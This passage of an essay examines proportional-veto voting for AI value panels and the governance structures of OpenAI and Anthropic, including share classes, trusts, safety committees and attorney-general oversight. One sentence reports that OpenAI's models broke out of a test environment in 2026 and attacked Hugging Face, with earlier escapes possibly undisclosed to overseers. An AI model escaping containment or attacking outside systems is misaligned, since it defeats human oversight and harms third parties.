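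Padding the list with terrible options can also waste a minority's vetoes. Suppose the developer adds five insulting wordings that all 100 people rank below the original 10. The bloc of 25 now has three vetoes, but all three go to insulting wordings. The bloc can no longer veto wording 1, and the core grows to wordings 1 to 6.

The developer can fix this fairly easily by deleting the options that everyone ranks at the bottom and recalculating the vetoes, which restores the original result. Giving the panel enough time to propose and approve the list before ranking it would also deal with missing options. But the same bloc of 60 might control that vote, so each bloc should be able to add a few wordings without the majority's permission.

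### Near-copies

Copies are harder to deal with because they don't have to look like sabotage. Suppose the developer adds two light rewordings of wording 1, and everyone thinks the original is the best of the three. The list now has 12 options. The bloc of 25 still has two vetoes, but it needs three to exclude every version of wording 1. The core moves from wordings 3, 4 and 5 to wordings 1, 2 and 3.

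Copies can have the opposite effect in a plurality vote. In an example from *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022), option *a* beats *b* by 62 votes to 38. When a copy of *a* joins the ballot, the 62 voters split 28 to 34 between *a* and its copy, and *b* wins with 38. A company can similarly weaken one class of shareholders by creating more shares of another, as in *Dickey Clay*.

The researchers in Anthropic's public experiment merged duplicates, which helps, but somebody has to decide when two wordings differ enough to count separately. Chooi and colleagues think ignoring copies can also be a mistake. Suppose a language model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If the neutral statements count as one option, a slight majority that prefers the insult can choose it, but if all 100 statements count separately, a small minority can block it.

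They would instead agree in advance on how to generate the statements, for example by drawing random people from the population and writing one statement for each. A view would then get more versions only if more people held it. This is sensible if the draw is random and outsiders can check it. If the developer can adjust the model that writes the statements unnoticed, it can change every group's veto without changing the voting rule.

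### False rankings

The bloc of 60 can gain by lying. It knows that the bloc of 15 will exclude wording 10 anyway, so it moves wording 10 up to fifth place and uses the spare veto on wording 5. The core shrinks to wordings 3 and 4, and simultaneous veto ends in a tie between them instead of a win for wording 4.

The trick can backfire. Suppose the bloc of 15 also tries it, moving wording 10 up to fifth place and wording 1 down to last so that its veto falls on wording 1. Wording 10 then enters the core, although both blocs like it least. A shareholder who holds out for a higher price also gambles, but the veto rule offers no payment to extract, and each false objection uses up a veto that the group may need. Blocs could still trade favors across the panel's 20 questions.

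Ianovski and Kondratev show that a computer can quickly find a useful lie for a voter who knows everyone else's ranking and cares about the worst surviving option. Keeping rankings secret until voting closes would make this harder, though the blocs' views on animals are fairly easy to guess. They also cite earlier work that found that, under Mueller's procedure, equally sophisticated voters should reach the same result as honest ones. That finding is less reassuring if one bloc has a professional campaign and the others are ordinary users.

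### When 11 people can remove a safeguard

Suppose the panel ranks 10 rules for a model that screens job applications, and only one rule guarantees rejected applicants an explanation. Eighty-nine people rank it first. The other 11, who are employers, exclude it by ranking it last. With 20 rules, six people could exclude one this way.

This resembles the old unanimity rule for mergers, but the employers have much less power than a single holdout had, because they can exclude only one of the 10 rules and can't prevent a decision. If two of the rules guaranteed an explanation, at least one would survive their veto. The panel could also use Kizilkaya and Kempe's rule with *k* = 5. The safeguard would then have 89 points and the employers only 55 vetoes. It would take 17 opponents to be sure of excluding it, since they would have 85 vetoes against at most 83 points. The approval-weighted core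 would not help, because 11/89 is more than a tenth.

It is safer to decide the most important protections before the vote, as Ahn proposes for basic rights. The panel would then rank only rules that include an explanation. Someone would have to defend that choice to the employers, who could fairly complain that the developer had removed the options they wanted. Rejected applicants may have the better claim, but they can't exclude any rule unless the developer gives them seats on the panel.

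## Votes and guardians inside AI developers, 2023 to 2026

A developer that gives rejected applicants seats on a panel can also take those seats away, and its board of directors has the final say. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to stop investors from fully controlling their boards by relying on guardians, which are people or bodies with power over a company's mission but no ordinary investor's stake in its profits. Guardians are supposed to look after outsiders who have no vote, and their first serious test came at OpenAI.

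### Four days without Sam Altman

In 2023, OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a business. Its directors chose their own successors, and investors could not remove them. On 17 November the directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back four days later (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Most of the directors who had removed him then left.

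OpenAI's board had the legal power to fire Altman, but it needed the staff to stay and the investors to keep funding the company. Neither group had a vote on the decision, but pressure from both reversed it in less than a week.

The directors' reasons are still in dispute. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, think the directors acted at least partly because they believed OpenAI's safety mission required it. An independent review instead attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust and found that safety concerns had not prompted it.

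### What the OpenAI Foundation controls

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received about 26% of the company, a stake that Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) put at $130 billion. Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest. The Foundation therefore has a very large financial interest in the company it is supposed to restrain, which is unusual for a guardian.

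Its control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, and not from the 26%. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI says that these shares give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, along with the power to remove them. They also work like a class vote. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change its stated mission or its governance guidelines;
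- sell itself or its material assets;
- create most kinds of new shares that vote on directors;
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the rights of the Class N holder.

The last of these covers changes made "by way of merger or otherwise", so it seems to avoid the gap that let The Trade Desk move to Nevada with a simple majority vote. The rights last as long as the Foundation keeps its Class N shares, which its board can give up.

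When deciding safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the investors' returns. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions and halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board.

In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman now provides some evidence. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan, quotes him as saying that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. OpenAI has not explained when or why this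 happened, so it is hard to know whether either delay hurt the company much.

The campaign is more critical of the events of summer 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. It could not establish whether OpenAI had told the committee about earlier escapes. The committee's members are all part-time, and the campaign found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone specifically to oversee the company.

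The two boards also overlap almost completely, which makes it awkward for the Foundation's directors to overrule the company's. One of the state's conditions, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), is that within a year at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, must not serve on the company's board. Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had not yet named the second. The appointment of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in September 2026 appears to meet the condition, since he attends the company's board only as a nonvoting observer.

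The committee's power over a contested provision depends largely on whether the provision concerns "safety and security", and OpenAI has not published its interpretation of that phrase. A rule against helping with biological weapons surely qualifies. A rule on erotica might, because teenagers use the product. A default answer on killing animals for food almost certainly doesn't, so the committee would have no power over it and the directors could consider investors' returns.

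### The attorney general as enforcer

The California attorney general supervises charities and their assets in the state, which is why OpenAI had to negotiate with him. He doesn't need a minimum stake to sue OpenAI, as a shareholder of Tesla does to sue Tesla. His agreement with OpenAI sends disputes to a court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without his written consent.

The Foundation must also give him 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a material reduction in its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. He can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome much better than OpenAI's first proposal, though still contrary to the charity's purpose.

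His role resembles the British minister's in unfair prejudice cases. But the agreement applies only to the attorney general and OpenAI, so a user can't sue for a breach. The list of changes that require notice doesn't include changes to the Model Spec.

There is also good reason to keep him away from most contested clauses. If he used his influence over OpenAI to get a different answer on abortion, for example, OpenAI could object under the First Amendment. His power is better suited to checking that the Foundation's directors are doing their job.

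### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic chose its guardians without pressure from a regulator. Its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that a public benefit corporation allows directors to consider the public but does not make them accountable to it. The company therefore created a trust with financially disinterested trustees and power over the board. Before going public in November 2026, it added a second source of control, this one for its founders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed that October, describes five classes of shares.

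| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
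| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

Classes F and T have one share each. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the Class F share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders remaining in their jointly owned company. The Class T share has no expiry date. Class N shares, whose holders include Amazon and Google, generally become Class A shares when an unconnected buyer acquires them.

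The board has seven seats. The trust fills four, and the founders' Class F share determines who fills the other three. Class A shares can never carry more than 49.9% of the general vote, however many the public buys. Public shareholders matter only if a majority of the founders cannot agree, because the Class F vote is then split in the same proportions as the Class A vote.

Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Lichtenberg's figures imply that the seven together own roughly 10% of the company, and they have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings. Doing so would leave them with about 2% of the company and a majority of the general votes, which is close to what Cloudflare's founders were seeking. Delaware's weaker review of deals with controllers makes this gap between ownership and votes more worrying for the other shareholders.

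Unlike Cloudflare's founders, Anthropic's don't choose most of the directors. They also intend to give away most of their money, so they probably want control for some reason other than wealth. Goshen and Hamdani's idea of idiosyncratic vision fits them fairly well. Someone who dislikes a clause in Claude's constitution has more reason to fear that the founders will sincerely disagree than that they will enrich themselves.

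### Who can overrule the trust

The trust has five seats, four of them filled as of October 2026. The trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The founders helped select the first trustees, and trustees elect their successors, with no role for users.

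The trust would be a weak guardian if the people it restrains could easily abolish it. In May 2026, Fried and Reiter described a "kill switch" that let a supermajority of stockholders dismiss the trustees, but its full details were not public. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) examined the company's charter shortly before the prospectus appeared and found that it gave other shareholders no way to override the trust. Turning the Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. Any power to dissolve the trust would therefore have to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

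The prospectus introduced the founders' share and the employees' Class E. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads this as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker describes any change to the structure as very difficult because several parties have to agree. Both can be true, because a coalition can be hard to assemble and still have the power to act. At OpenAI, the employees sided with Altman. If Mowshowitz is right, the trust's independence depends partly on whether Anthropic's employees would side with the trust against the founders.

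Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, with members serving three-year terms. Only about a third of the seats would come up for election in any year, so a new majority shareholder could not replace all the directors at once. If someone else obtained the Class T share, the company's public benefit provisions would still bind the directors.

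None of this lets the trustees edit Claude's constitution. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management and strategy under the prospectus. Executives and staff decide how to train and moderate Claude, under the board's supervision. A trustee who objected to a clause about killing animals could offer advice or, in an extreme case, help replace the directors, who oversee the clause's writers only through the executives. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had found no explicit rule giving the board the decision even on whether to release a dangerous model.

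### The lesson of Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter think that guardians whom investors can't remove may harm both the investors and the mission. They know of only three companies whose guardians had a mission sharply at odds with investors' interests from the start: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics usually expect guardians to do too little, because the company needs money from the investors whom the guardians are meant to resist. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may also do too much, because nobody can fire them for a mistake and a goal as broad as benefiting humanity is too vague to base rewards on.

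Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to give it a separate board controlled by independent directors, who chose their own successors. These directors could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission, while Unilever ran the brand's operations and finances. For about 20 years the two sides settled their differences in private.

In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's directors announced over Unilever's objections that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's license. Boycotts followed, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute. In 2022, Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories it controls, although the directors had wanted those sales to stop.

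Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. They write that firing Altman nearly wiped out the investors, and that the researchers who seemed most concerned about safety later left to start ventures that could compete with OpenAI. They predict that few companies will choose such guardians again.

Fried and Reiter acknowledge that two cases are not many. Both cases can also be interpreted differently. Ben & Jerry's directors failed because Unilever bypassed them, which might mean that they had too little power. If the review was right that OpenAI's board acted because of a breakdown in trust, the episode provides little evidence about what happens when guardians defend a mission. Fried has also served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes, though he and Reiter do not say which.

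The Ben & Jerry's case is more persuasive as a warning about contested values. The company's directors took a position on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, which divides its customers. A commitment to social justice could not settle the disagreement, because people on both sides believe justice supports their view. Neither the customers nor the people living in the affected places had a vote in the dispute.

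### Why insulate guardians at all?

The case for insulating guardians from investors is that investors will most want to remove them when outsiders most need their protection. Suppose releasing a model would earn investors $1 billion and cause $5 billion of harm to other people. If investors can dismiss guardians who block the release, they stand to gain $1 billion by doing so. Fried and Reiter accept that a kill switch makes guardians more likely to do too little, that AI could seriously threaten humanity, and that governments have a limited ability to regulate it.

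A high threshold for dismissing guardians is a reasonable compromise. If dismissal takes 80 of 100 votes, investors with 21 can block it. Some might well do so if they care even slightly about harm to strangers, as Hart and Zingales suppose. But guardians at one developer can't stop another from releasing a similar model, so the outsiders may suffer the $5 billion of harm anyway.

Insulation also leaves open whom the guardians answer to. Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals". That is tolerable when almost everyone wants the same thing, such as a model that doesn't help terrorists. But on the question about animals, which the panel splits on, an insulated guardian only adds another opinion, and the bloc of 25 can't influence the guardian any more than it can influence the bloc of 60.

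### Power without votes

Formally insulating guardians may not work in practice. Weiss argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that people who control a startup's money, computing power or knowledge can influence its guardians without holding formal control. Even a guardian who cares only about society may give in if the company would otherwise fail. This describes the pressure on OpenAI's board in November 2023 well.

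Anthropic could face similar pressure. Mowshowitz estimates that it has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing. Amazon and Google are among its main suppliers, so they have more influence than their Class N shares give them. Anthropic would probably respond faster to a supplier that threatened to delay new computers than to the owner of a million Class A shares.

Weiss also doubts that guardians are well placed to notice problems, because they know less than the people who build the models. This is especially true of behavior specifications, because the staff write the text, choose the training prompts and see the test results, while a trustee or outside director mostly sees what the staff report. A guardian might insist on balanced treatment of a moral question and never learn that the finished model does not provide it.

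Weiss also worries that unusual structures will drive away the money and talent that responsible developers need. Anthropic's experience counts against this, at least for a successful company. According to Mowshowitz, it had raised $141 billion by the time it filed its prospectus. A less successful developer might have to give up its guardians to attract funding.

### Letting the community own the model

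In a community-owned model, the stakeholders would own the model together and vote on its values themselves, instead of having guardians decide for them. This would give some outsiders votes, but how much those votes matter would depend on how the community counts them. Projects that raise money by selling shares or digital tokens often give people votes in proportion to their holdings.

Suppose the 100-person panel owns the model. Each member of the blocs of 60 and 15 has a stake of $1,000, while each member of the bloc of 25 can afford only $100. The bloc of 25 is a quarter of the panel but owns 3.2% of the total stake. Weighting votes by stake doesn't change the result under majority rule, because the bloc of 60 wins either way, but it greatly reduces the power of the bloc of 25 under the proportional veto.

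| | One vote per person | Votes in proportion to stake |
|---|---|---|
| Vetoes for the bloc of 60 | 5 | 7 |
| Vetoes for the bloc of 25 | 2 | 0 |
| Vetoes for the bloc of 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Wordings left in the core | 3, 4 and 5 | 1, 2 and 3 |

Wording 1, which the bloc of 25 likes least, is possible again. To get both vetoes back, each of the 25 would need a stake of more than $750, so a rule meant to protect minorities would protect only those who could pay.

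The community could soften this by making votes grow with the square root of a stake. Someone with $1,000 would have about 3.2 times as many votes as someone with $100, instead of 10 times. The bloc of 25 would have 9.5% of the votes, just short of the share it needs for a single veto. But a member with $1,000 could split it among 10 accounts of $100 and more than triple their votes. The community would have to check everyone's identity to prevent this, and if it does that, it might as well give each person one vote.

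Equal votes would still leave out people who have no ownership stake. A job applicant might never have heard of the community that owns an employer's screening model. If membership were free to anyone the model affects, the members would have to decide who counts as affected, and an existing majority could define the term in its own favor.

### Who could enforce a right over a clause?

The arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic protect different people, and most of them affect a contested clause only indirectly.

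| Arrangement | Whom or what it protects | Power over a contested clause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's Class N shares | The charitable mission and the Foundation's control | Choosing the directors |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The public, against dangerous models | Only if the clause concerns safety or security |
| Agreement with California's attorney general | The charity's assets and mission | None directly |
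| Anthropic's Class F share | The founders' control | Deciding three seats on the board |
| Anthropic's Class T share | The public benefit mission | Choosing four directors |
| Anthropic's Class A shares | Investors' claim on profits | Almost none |

None of them gives a user or an affected group an enforceable right over a contested provision. Both companies are public benefit corporations, so their directors must consider the people their company affects, but those people can't sue if the directors fail to. Under section 367 of Delaware's company law, only shareholders can sue, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

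Twenty thousand vegetarians could each buy $100 of Anthropic stock and sue together, but they would have to show that the directors failed to balance everyone's interests when the staff wrote a sentence about meat. Delaware law protects directors' balancing decisions if they are informed and disinterested and some sensible person would approve them.
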